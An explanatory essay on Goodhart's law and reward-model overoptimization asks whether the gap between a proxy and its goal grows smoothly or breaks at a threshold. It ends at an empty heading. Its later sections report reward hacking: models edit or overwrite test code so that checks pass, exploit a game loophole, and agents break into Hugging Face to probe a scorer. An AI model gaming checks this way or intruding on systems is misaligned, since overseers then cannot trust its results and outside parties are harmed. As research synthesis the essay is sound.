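# Does the gap between a metric and its goal grow smoothly or break at a threshold?

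## Proxies, targets and three ways a relation can break

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimize because they cannot easily measure the thing they want, which is called the target. Exam scores are a proxy for learning, profit is a proxy for value to customers, and the reward score used in training a language model is a proxy for the quality of its answers. Proxies can work well for years. But there is usually some way to raise the proxy that does nothing for the target or harms it, and the harder anyone optimizes the proxy, the more likely they are to find it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. Almost everyone agrees that a proxy and its target can diverge, but there is disagreement about whether they diverge gradually as optimization gets stronger, or barely at all up to some point and then suddenly.

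A school that wants its pupils to learn mathematics may set an exam to find out whether they have. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) lists test scores and knowledge as one pair of proxy and goal, alongside publication counts and good research, or votes and the representation of voters. Braganza argues that the score and the knowledge will differ because a score has to arrive soon, so it leaves out whatever shows up only years later, and has to be affordable, so the test has a limited number of questions. He does not conclude that schools should give up exams, because decisions require ranking and ranking requires a single scale.

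Now suppose the education ministry ties the school's budget to its average score. Teachers drop the topics that never come up, drill the question formats that always do, and scores rise by twenty points. Part of that rise is real, because drilling equations still teaches pupils some mathematics. The proxy gap is the amount by which the target falls short of what the proxy indicates, so if pupils have gained only twelve points' worth of mathematics, the gap is eight points. Optimization pressure is how strongly the school is pushed to raise its score, which here includes the money at stake and everything teachers do in response to it. If further drilling still raises scores but reduces what pupils know, the school has reached what machine-learning researchers call overoptimization.

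Both the gap and the pressure are hard to measure. A gap in points makes sense only if the metric and the goal are on the same scale, and learning has no natural unit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked around this experimentally by using a large fixed reward model as the target, but they still had to shift and rescale the scores before comparing them.

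Researchers define pressure in several ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model it as a cut-off. The decision-maker accepts only states in which the metric is at least *c*, and raising *c* raises the pressure. A university that admits the top hundredth of applicants by exam score therefore applies much more pressure than one that admits the top half. Gao and colleagues instead measure how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point (the KL divergence), and they warn against using that figure to compare different methods of optimization. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software agents in simulated traffic, epidemics and other settings. They define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on model size, training time and the precision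 of the agent's actions and observations. A curve plotted against one of these measures may change shape when plotted against another.

### Goodhart's remark and the four mechanisms

Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, originally said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant). Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law is not a warning about spurious correlations. A regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place during the period the data cover. For example, exam scores may really have tracked learning when nobody's budget depended on them.

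The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; Gao and colleagues trace it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In that sentence "target" means the number people aim at, whereas here it means the thing the number stands for. The closely related Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell describes a matter of degree and Goodhart uses the verb "collapse", but neither specifies whether the gap grows smoothly or breaks at a threshold.

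Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four mechanisms, which the exam illustrates well enough:

- Regressional: selecting for high scores also selects for luck, so the top scorers know less than their marks suggest.
- Extremal: selection pushes scores into a range where the relation that held among ordinary scores no longer holds.
- Causal: the person who relies on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the target, as when a teacher trains general test technique or simply alters the marks.
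- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the link, as when pupils memorize leaked questions because they know that admission depends on the score.

Whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on who relies on the measure. When a teacher alters marks, the case is causal if the teacher relies on them and adversarial if the ministry does.

These mechanisms do not all produce the same shape of gap. In its simplest form, regressional error makes the gap grow smoothly. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the score equals knowledge plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For each extra point of score, expected knowledge rises by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the variance of knowledge divided by the total variance. If the variance of knowledge is three times that of luck, a pupil who scores twenty points above average on the exam is expected to be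 fifteen points above average in knowledge, and a pupil who scores forty above is expected to be thirty above. The gap doubles from five points to ten, but the better scorer is still expected to know more. Under these assumptions, luck alone can never make the expected value of the target fall as the score rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal failure. In the first, the metric leaves out terms that are too small to notice in the ordinary range but matter more and more outside it. This failure could look quite gradual. The second is a change of regime, in which one relation holds up to a boundary and another beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. They also note that in causal failure, extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones. Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak to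 produce adversarial failure, and suggest that it might come with abrupt changes that break the smooth trends they measured.

The taxonomy leaves the question open, and it does not imply that pressure must end in harm. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the shared finding of this literature as a gap that widens with pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always reduce the target. Both can be true, as in the example of the lucky pupils, where the gap widens without limit while the target keeps rising.

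### Three things called a threshold

Someone who says that a proxy breaks at a threshold may mean a turning point, a phase transition or a tipping point. A turning point is the pressure at which the target peaks, and the curve may be smooth throughout. A phase transition is a sharp change in both behaviour and the target over a small rise in pressure or capability. A tipping point is a level past which a system's own feedback carries it into another state. Tipping often brings hysteresis, which means the pressure has to fall well below the tipping point before the old state returns.

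The three schools in the table and their numbers are invented. Pressure on each school rises from level 1 to level 5 and then falls. Exam scores respond to the pressure in the same way at all three, and only the effect on learning differs.

| Direction | Pressure | Exam score (proxy) | Learning, turning point | Learning, phase transition | Learning, tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
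| Rising | 2 | 60 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| Rising | 3 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Rising | 4 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 30 |
| Rising | 5 | 90 | 56 | 27 | 27 |
| Falling | 4 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 30 |
| Falling | 3 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 33 |
| Falling | 2 | 60 | 59 | 58 | 36 |
| Falling | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At the turning-point school, learning changes by +9, +4, −1 and −6 as pressure rises, each change five points lower than the last. Anyone who had measured learning at the first three levels could have forecast the decline. Learning peaks at level 3, but there is no break there, and the gap had already opened. It is 1, 7, 18 and 34 at levels 2 to 5.

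At the phase-transition school, the first three levels look slightly better, if anything. The gap then jumps from 6 points at level 3 to 50 at level 4, but easing off to level 3 is enough to restore everything.

At the tipping-point school, going back to level 3 yields 33 points of learning instead of the earlier 64, and learning recovers only at level 1. Perhaps the teachers who could do more than drill have left, and those who stayed are training their successors.

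The last two columns are identical while pressure is rising, so data collected during the rise cannot distinguish them, however much there is. Pan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each model size, so their experiments can show a sharp drop in the target but not whether a system that has crossed the threshold would return along the same path when pressure eases. Ecologists have long drawn this distinction. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) separates ecosystems that respond more strongly near a critical level from those whose response curve folds back on itself, so that the same conditions permit two stable states. Shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis as nutrients build up, while deeper lakes may show none.

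Usage outside ecology is looser. Global Tipping Points (2023) requires change that perpetuates itself beyond a threshold but explicitly allows tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible, whereas the 2025 Global Tipping Points report describes self-propelling change to an alternative stable state. Walker and Meyers (2004) compiled a database of ecological thresholds of every kind and wanted to separate systems with a single attractor (a state they settle toward) from systems with more than one, because the difference can have profound consequences for management. The narrow sense, which requires a second self-sustaining state, is also the useful one for proxies, because correcting late is then far harder than correcting early.

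A gap that grows smoothly can still cause sudden harm, because the damage function, which relates the size of a gap to the harm it does, has its own shape. Suppose a hospital needs staff with at least 60 points of mathematics to calculate doses safely. Leavers from the turning-point school have 62 points at level 4 and 56 at level 5, so dosing errors could go from rare to common between those levels, even though learning fell by only six points along a smooth curve. Conversely, learning could fall sharply at a school whose exam nobody uses, with little effect outside the school. A record of sudden accidents is therefore weak evidence that the gap itself opened suddenly.

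### Why the shape matters

If the gap grows smoothly, a regulator can check the target now and then, extrapolate, and stop near the target's peak. If there is a phase transition, the same checks show no problem until it has happened. If the system tips, even a prompt response may come too late for an easy recovery.

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. People can find out by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help bring about the society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal because it can try a huge number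 of strategies. In his scenario, companies that once profited by serving customers would come to profit by manipulating them and capturing regulators. For a while people would notice the problems and patch the proxies. Eventually the patching would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand it over to systems that also pursue something measurable.

Christiano calls this a "slow-rolling catastrophe". People really would be getting richer for some time, informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might be no "discrete point" at which a consensus formed that it was. In the second half of his essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so is useful to them. Then, during a war or some other shock, failures cascade past the point of recovery. He describes this as a "rapid phase transition",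 though an irreversible cascade is closer to tipping in the sense used here. He also doubts that a clean line separates the two halves. The essay is a reasoned scenario without measurements, and Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

There are four competing views of the relation's shape. The first is that the target rises, peaks and declines along a smooth, predictable curve, as Gao and colleagues found when they optimized language models against learned reward models. The second is that a sufficiently capable system switches to a qualitatively different way of raising the proxy and the target drops sharply with little warning, as happened in some of the simulations by Pan and colleagues. The third, modeled on lakes and reefs, is that the outcome depends on feedback within the society or ecosystem, which can lock in a collapse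 once it starts. The fourth is that local breaks are real but average out. Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) argue this for life on land in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, since conditions and responses vary from place to place and the continents are only weakly connected.

A sceptic can accept the laboratory evidence for both the smooth curve and the capability threshold and still doubt that it shows how a school system or a market will behave. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judgement as the target, and they acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people intend. The agents of Pan and colleagues each pursued one fixed proxy in a simulator. In an economy, many parties pursue many proxies at once and sometimes change them when the results are embarrassing, and nobody has a reference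 score for welfare with which to plot the curve.

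## The case that the gap grows smoothly and predictably

Economies have no reference score for the true goal, but researchers can build one in a laboratory. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and their curves remain the best evidence that the gap between a proxy and its goal can widen gradually. On this view, someone who has observed only mild optimization can also predict roughly where the goal score will peak and how fast it will fall afterwards.

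### The experiment

Companies that train language models on human feedback pay people to compare pairs of answers. They train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then optimize the language model to score well with the reward model. Plotting the target, people's own judgement, would be expensive because people would have to judge a great many answers at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used a large model, the gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whose count is a rough guide to its size).

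The experimenters used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for checking. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and all were smaller than the gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain that this difference in size represents how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

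The experimenters then applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model never changes, and pressure rises with n. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter adjusts the model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both methods, KL divergence, in units called nats, measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms throughout, so sampling 10 answers gives 1.4 nats and sampling 1,000 gives 5.9. Reinforcement learning reaches a similar result at a much larger KL divergence, so the experimenters warn against using KL divergence to compare methods.

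### Two laws and where they peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gain in the target over the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their data:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, a determines how fast the target rises at first, and b determines how soon it bends down. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, with a slope greater than a. The paper attributes this difference to regressional error, and attributes b mostly to extremal failure, as answers drift out of the range on which the proxy was trained.

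Under the best-of-n law, the slope of the target is a − 2bd, so the target peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b), and falls back to its starting level at d = a/b. The values below show the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in target (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
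| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten answers per question give more than four fifths of the best possible gain. Using 1,000 answers, almost seven times the number at which the gain peaks, loses 5% of that best gain. The gain disappears entirely only at 24 million answers per question.

The reinforcement-learning law peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d, and returns to zero 2.7 times as far out, at d = exp(a/b). (It cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.) With the same two constants, the peak lies at d = 20, or about 400 nats. Because the ratio a/b is in an exponent, small errors in the constants shift the peak much more here. If b were 0.275, a tenth higher, the peak would come at about 195 nats, less than half as far. But the top of the curve is broad, so someone who trained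 on to 400 nats by mistake would still keep about 92% of the best available gain. For anyone managing a proxy, the most attractive feature of a smooth curve is that missing the peak by a moderate distance loses little of the gain, even though the peak may be hard to locate.

### How far the laws could forecast

The most persuasive result is a forecast, because it is easy to fit a hump to data after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before seeing any data beyond n = 1,000, about 6 nats. When they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the target followed the formula. In the invented table, this would be like predicting the fifth row from the first four. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning law from short distances to longer ones, but they claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

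The constants were regular too. As proxies grew from millions to billions of parameters, both best-of-n constants changed along roughly logarithmic trends. In reinforcement learning a could be held at one value for all sizes while b fell smoothly, so larger proxies peaked later and higher. This means that someone could estimate the peak for a proxy of a size nobody had yet trained. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

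The comparison of optimizers matters more for the dispute over capability. The experimenters optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger model started out better and had less to gain. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, both models' target scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and target was almost the same. So a fivefold increase in the optimizer's size did not make it noticeably better at exploiting the proxy. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, and more capable agents have behaved very differently in other environments, as the next section describes.

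As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these runs, the penalty limited how far the target moved along its curve but did not raise the curve, so it had the same effect on the target as ending training early. This result may depend heavily on the settings used.

One reason not to read too much into the smoothness is that the curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold model's score can rise and fall in ways the average curve doesn't predict. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, which the gold model scored highly. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored poorly, and the best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored slightly higher than the sponge.

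The other concerns best-of-n itself, which cannot produce a sudden drop. When an experimenter adds one more answer to n existing ones, the new answer has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being selected. The average target can therefore change by at most that fraction of its full range, however inaccurate the proxy is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the proxy agreed perfectly with the target except among the highest-scoring answers, where the relation was reversed. Despite this abrupt break, the average target rose and then declined smoothly as n grew. A smooth best-of-n curve is thus compatible with an abrupt break in the underlying relation. The reinforcement-learning curves are better evidence for the gradual view, because this mathematical limit does not apply when the model's behaviour is itself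 changing.

### Retraining the proxy

If the gap opens gradually, there should be time to repair the proxy along the way. Developers do this by collecting fresh judgements on the model's latest answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the model travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage. Each stage covers d/k and yields (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the k stages gives

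R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b d log k to the target. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, a single proxy gives a gain of 5.0, and splitting the optimization into four stages adds another 6.9. The peak also becomes k times as far out and k times as high. Retraining leaves the regressional losses contained in a unchanged, because each new proxy has new noise.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The authors expected it to fail when the stages became too short. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds, with a language model of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. Retraining the proxy helped. With the first-round proxy, the target fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but with the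 retrained proxies it stayed positive. The gap between proxy and target narrowed each round, and it narrowed fastest when each new proxy learned from all the judgements collected so far.

The gains were much smaller than the formula suggests, though. For most methods they faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after all four. The most reliable procedure also restarted the language model from its original state each round, so the distances did not add up as the formula requires. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from an overoptimized model, it recovered poorly even with a better proxy. These results don't test the formula directly, but they support retraining as a remedy and cast doubt on the size of the predicted benefit. They also suggest that the outcome can depend on the path the model took to a given d, which a curve in d alone does not capture.

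### The curve after 2022

The original experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and some developers have since dropped the separate reward model. They use methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making preferred answers more likely relative to the starting model. These methods have no proxy score to query, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

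*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three direct alignment algorithms on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. The study varied how far each model could move from its starting point, and used GPT-4 to judge how often its summaries beat human ones. Under all three methods, performance rose and then fell as this distance, measured by KL divergence, increased. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, one of the three methods.

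Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement-learning law to these results, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as the best-of-n law, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The hump therefore also appears in a different family of methods, and the square-root scale is useful there too, but the data are not sufficient to determine which formula is right.

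*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested ordinary best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and found that the share of correct answers first rises with n and then falls. This is evidence that the hump in the studies above, which all use a model in place of human judgement, is not an artefact of the synthetic target. A more pessimistic selection rule kept accuracy rising as n increased, so the decline depends on how the proxy is used as well as on how good it is.

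Selecting on an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the target rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting on it can do no harm. Khalaf and colleagues allow for four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. They argue that under stated conditions the target changes direction at most once, which would make the peak easy to find by search. That seems too strong in general, since a target that goes up and down several times along the proxy's scale can change direction more than once.

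Work on coding agents is more relevant to current systems, but its evidence for predictability is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that among long programming tasks, the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. It calls this growth predictable, but program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and a longer task is not the same as stronger optimization. Forecasting may not require smooth growth. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used smaller training runs to predict when detectable cheating would begin in new runs, with an error of 11.3% in the median onset.

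### How much pressure a given amount of data supports

In the 2022 study, more comparisons produced a better proxy, but the constants did not vary as regularly with the amount of data as they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses how the constants depend on the amount of data and derives a limit on how much any policy can gain.

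They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a fraction p of the stock relevant. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, made before anyone knows the question, and may move at most K nats from the starting model. The gain in the target is then at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

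The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). A budget of K nats allows roughly a choice among eᴷ answers, so the limit is σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question at hand, and the trainer knows nothing about the rest. The limit therefore depends on the smaller of eᴷ and 2pM. While eᴷ is smaller, the limit grows with √K, and so in proportion to d, as the target does early in the best-of-n law. Once K exceeds log(2pM), further pressure no longer raises the limit.

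They advise increasing K in step with log(pM), because a slower increase wastes data and a faster one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons allow K to rise by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many answers. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. Since nobody knows p for a real system, developers can use this rule to decide how fast to increase K, but they still have to find its level by experiment.

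To test the relation, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers (about 8 nats) for each of 128 new questions. For each proxy they recorded the highest gain in the target. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and for 95 to 96% when simulated disagreement had flipped about a third of the labels. This is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (0.990 against 0.992).

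These percentages describe only the height of the peak as data increase, not the shape of the curve beyond it. Aouad and colleagues take the eventual decline from the 2022 study and, in discussing their own runs, claim neither a decline nor a plateau. Their theory suggests a plateau. It assumes that the proxy score of each answer is the best estimate of its quality given the comparisons, and with such a proxy a larger budget can stop helping but can never lower the expected target. A decline therefore requires a proxy that makes worse use of its data, as trained reward models evidently do. Their experiments also involved no reinforcement learning. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, where the average target is bound to change gradually.

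### Limits the authors acknowledge

Gao and colleagues regard the synthetic target as the main weakness of their study, because labels can be wrong about what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The people judging it were satisfied, so an experiment that treated their judgements as the truth would have found no gap. They also worry that two reward models may share errors that a reward model and a person do not. They had tested the laws in only one environment, apart from a visually similar result in a second.

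They also warned about adversarial failure. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems, unlike their own, would be strong enough to actively manipulate a proxy, so they advised caution in extrapolating the laws. The later studies of the curve do little to remove this doubt. The largest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained has 6.9 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues chose among answers from a 4-billion-parameter model without training it.

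## The case that the gap opens suddenly at a capability threshold

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable by increasing model size by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some of their simulations, larger agents switched from the strategy smaller ones had used to one that scored better on the proxy, and performance on the true goal fell sharply. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves when they varied the strength of the optimization, but their model sizes differed only by a factor of five.

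### Nine proxies in four simulators

The simulators covered road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The experimenters defined a true reward for each task and wrote nine flawed proxies. Some proxies included the right quantities but weighted them wrongly. Others replaced one quantity with another that sounds equivalent, such as average commute time with average speed, or measured only part of the road network. The experimenters trained agents on each proxy by reinforcement learning and scored them on the true reward.

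| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the target fall as models grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
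| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Performance on the target fell in five of the nine cases. Four of those falls were phase transitions, three of them in traffic. In the fifth case, insulin, the proxy was the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the target was the cost of treatment, as a patient short of money might see it. Larger models reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but at $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than the $1,350 emergency visits it prevented. The agents' behavior changed only in degree, and performance on the target declined smoothly.

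A "no" in the table applies only to model size. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, larger models did no harm, but with longer training the target rose at first and then fell. Giving the traffic agents finer control also lowered the target, while the proxy hardly changed.

### The merging car and the early lockdown

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent sets the acceleration of a few. Smaller agents merge, which slightly slows the cars already on the highway. Larger agents stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there.

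Some invented numbers show why stopping raises the proxy, average speed. Suppose there are twenty cars and the agent drives one. If it merges, all twenty travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other nineteen travel at 20 and the average rises to 19. Journey times can get worse, however. Over one kilometre, every car takes 56 seconds if the agent merges. If the agent's car instead waits ten minutes before setting off, the others take 50 seconds and it takes 650, so the average is 80. One stopped car can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth, but its delay can raise the average journey time without limit.

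In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. Each day it can tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules, which have five stages. The proxy combines public health and economic health, and the target also includes political cost. Larger agents tighten the rules earlier, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. The target falls because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. This failure is less convincing than the stopped car, because a health ministry might well prefer the larger agent's policy, and how bad that policy looks depends on the weight the experimenters gave to political cost.

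### Why trends give little warning

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends cannot catch every case. Below the threshold, the agents merge, so records of their behaviour do not show what a larger agent will do once it finds that stopping scores better. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the target would not have been enough either, because it was strongly positive in most of the tasks, including some in which the target later fell. It was negative only when speed was the proxy for commute time.

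The experimenters therefore tried to catch harmful agents by their behaviour. They gave each detector a small to medium-sized trusted agent, whose performance people had judged acceptable. The detector then had to classify other agents as acceptable or problematic without access to the target. It did this by comparing how likely the trusted agent and the other agent were to take each action in the same situations. Each detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

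Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The two that averaged the difference over a whole run reached 89% on a highway bottleneck, but only 53% and 55% on the ramp where agents raised the average speed by no longer merging. A third, which used the range of the difference during a run, scored 71% on that ramp and 88% on COVID-19, but 57% when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. Someone who did not know which failure to expect would not have known which detector to choose. The samples were also small. The COVID-19 task had six problematic agents and seven acceptable ones, so 88% means 37 correct pairs out of 42. These detectors can only detect harmful agents that already exist. That is some help before deployment, but it does not predict the size at which the next harmful agent will appear.

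### Sudden onset in language models

Developers now train many language models on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A model can score well either by solving the problem or by interfering with the check, a form of reward hacking. Several studies from 2026 track this behaviour during training. They measure optimization pressure in training steps instead of model size, so they test for a sudden switch but not directly for a capability threshold.

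Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the solution in another, and let them edit both. The proxy was whether the check passed, and the target was whether the arithmetic was right. Six of eight standard models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and they got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models on some 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to contain cheating. At first these models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning most were exploiting the check, and two peaked at 80 to 90% while their true performance stalled or fell. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never started cheating.

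Attempts to exploit a metric can fade before they succeed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tests their code. For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed their own versions, because they included real checks that their code could not pass. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems, so an inspection around step 20 would have suggested that the rewriting was going away. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this strategy took over. The same sequence appeared with five different random seeds for both models.

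The models went back to cheating because they earned too little reward honestly. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one of the two models never returned to cheating. Both returned to it sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. Wu and Tang had deliberately left the tests editable, and they do not claim that real training systems usually allow this.

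A switch can also happen without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models playing ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a loophole that gave away the solution. Three models found the loophole, often after several games, and after first using it, they almost always did so again. Some of this persistence could arise because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start. Two other models never used the loophole.

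Cheating can seem to appear suddenly during training even when its odds grow at a constant rate. Suppose the odds of a cheating answer start at one in 10,000 and double every ten steps. After 60 steps the model cheats in 0.6% of its answers, and a reviewer who reads fifty of them has a 73% chance of seeing no cheating. The rate reaches 9% after 100 steps and 93% after 170. Most of the drop in performance on the goal would happen in those last 70 steps.

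This may explain why Deng and colleagues could forecast a sudden onset, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. The initial rate of cheating did not determine onset, because the choice and order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected how fast cheating spread. Their simulator learned these effects from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter one. Its error was less than half that of a forecast based on running the planned training five times. However, Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and could label every hack, whereas the agents that stopped on the ramp had found a loophole that nobody had set up a simulator to count.

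Wu and Tang, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) and others, write that hacking can escalate from gaming a score to broader misalignment, including deception that persists after training. If so, the drop in the target on the original task would understate the damage.

In a recent incident involving far more capable systems, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking cybersecurity tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members and one contractor of the research nonprofit METR. According to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' reconstructed motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. According to Mother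 Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the test problems were impossible, and the agents were looking for cheats the automated evaluation would accept. The impossible problems resemble the shortage of honest reward in Wu and Tang's experiment, on a much larger scale.

The incident shows that current agents can investigate and attack the system that scores them, which is roughly the adversarial failure that Gao and colleagues warned about. But it is a single case, and weaker and stronger models were not compared on the same test, so it cannot show whether a threshold exists or where it lies. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

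### Stronger models with smaller gaps

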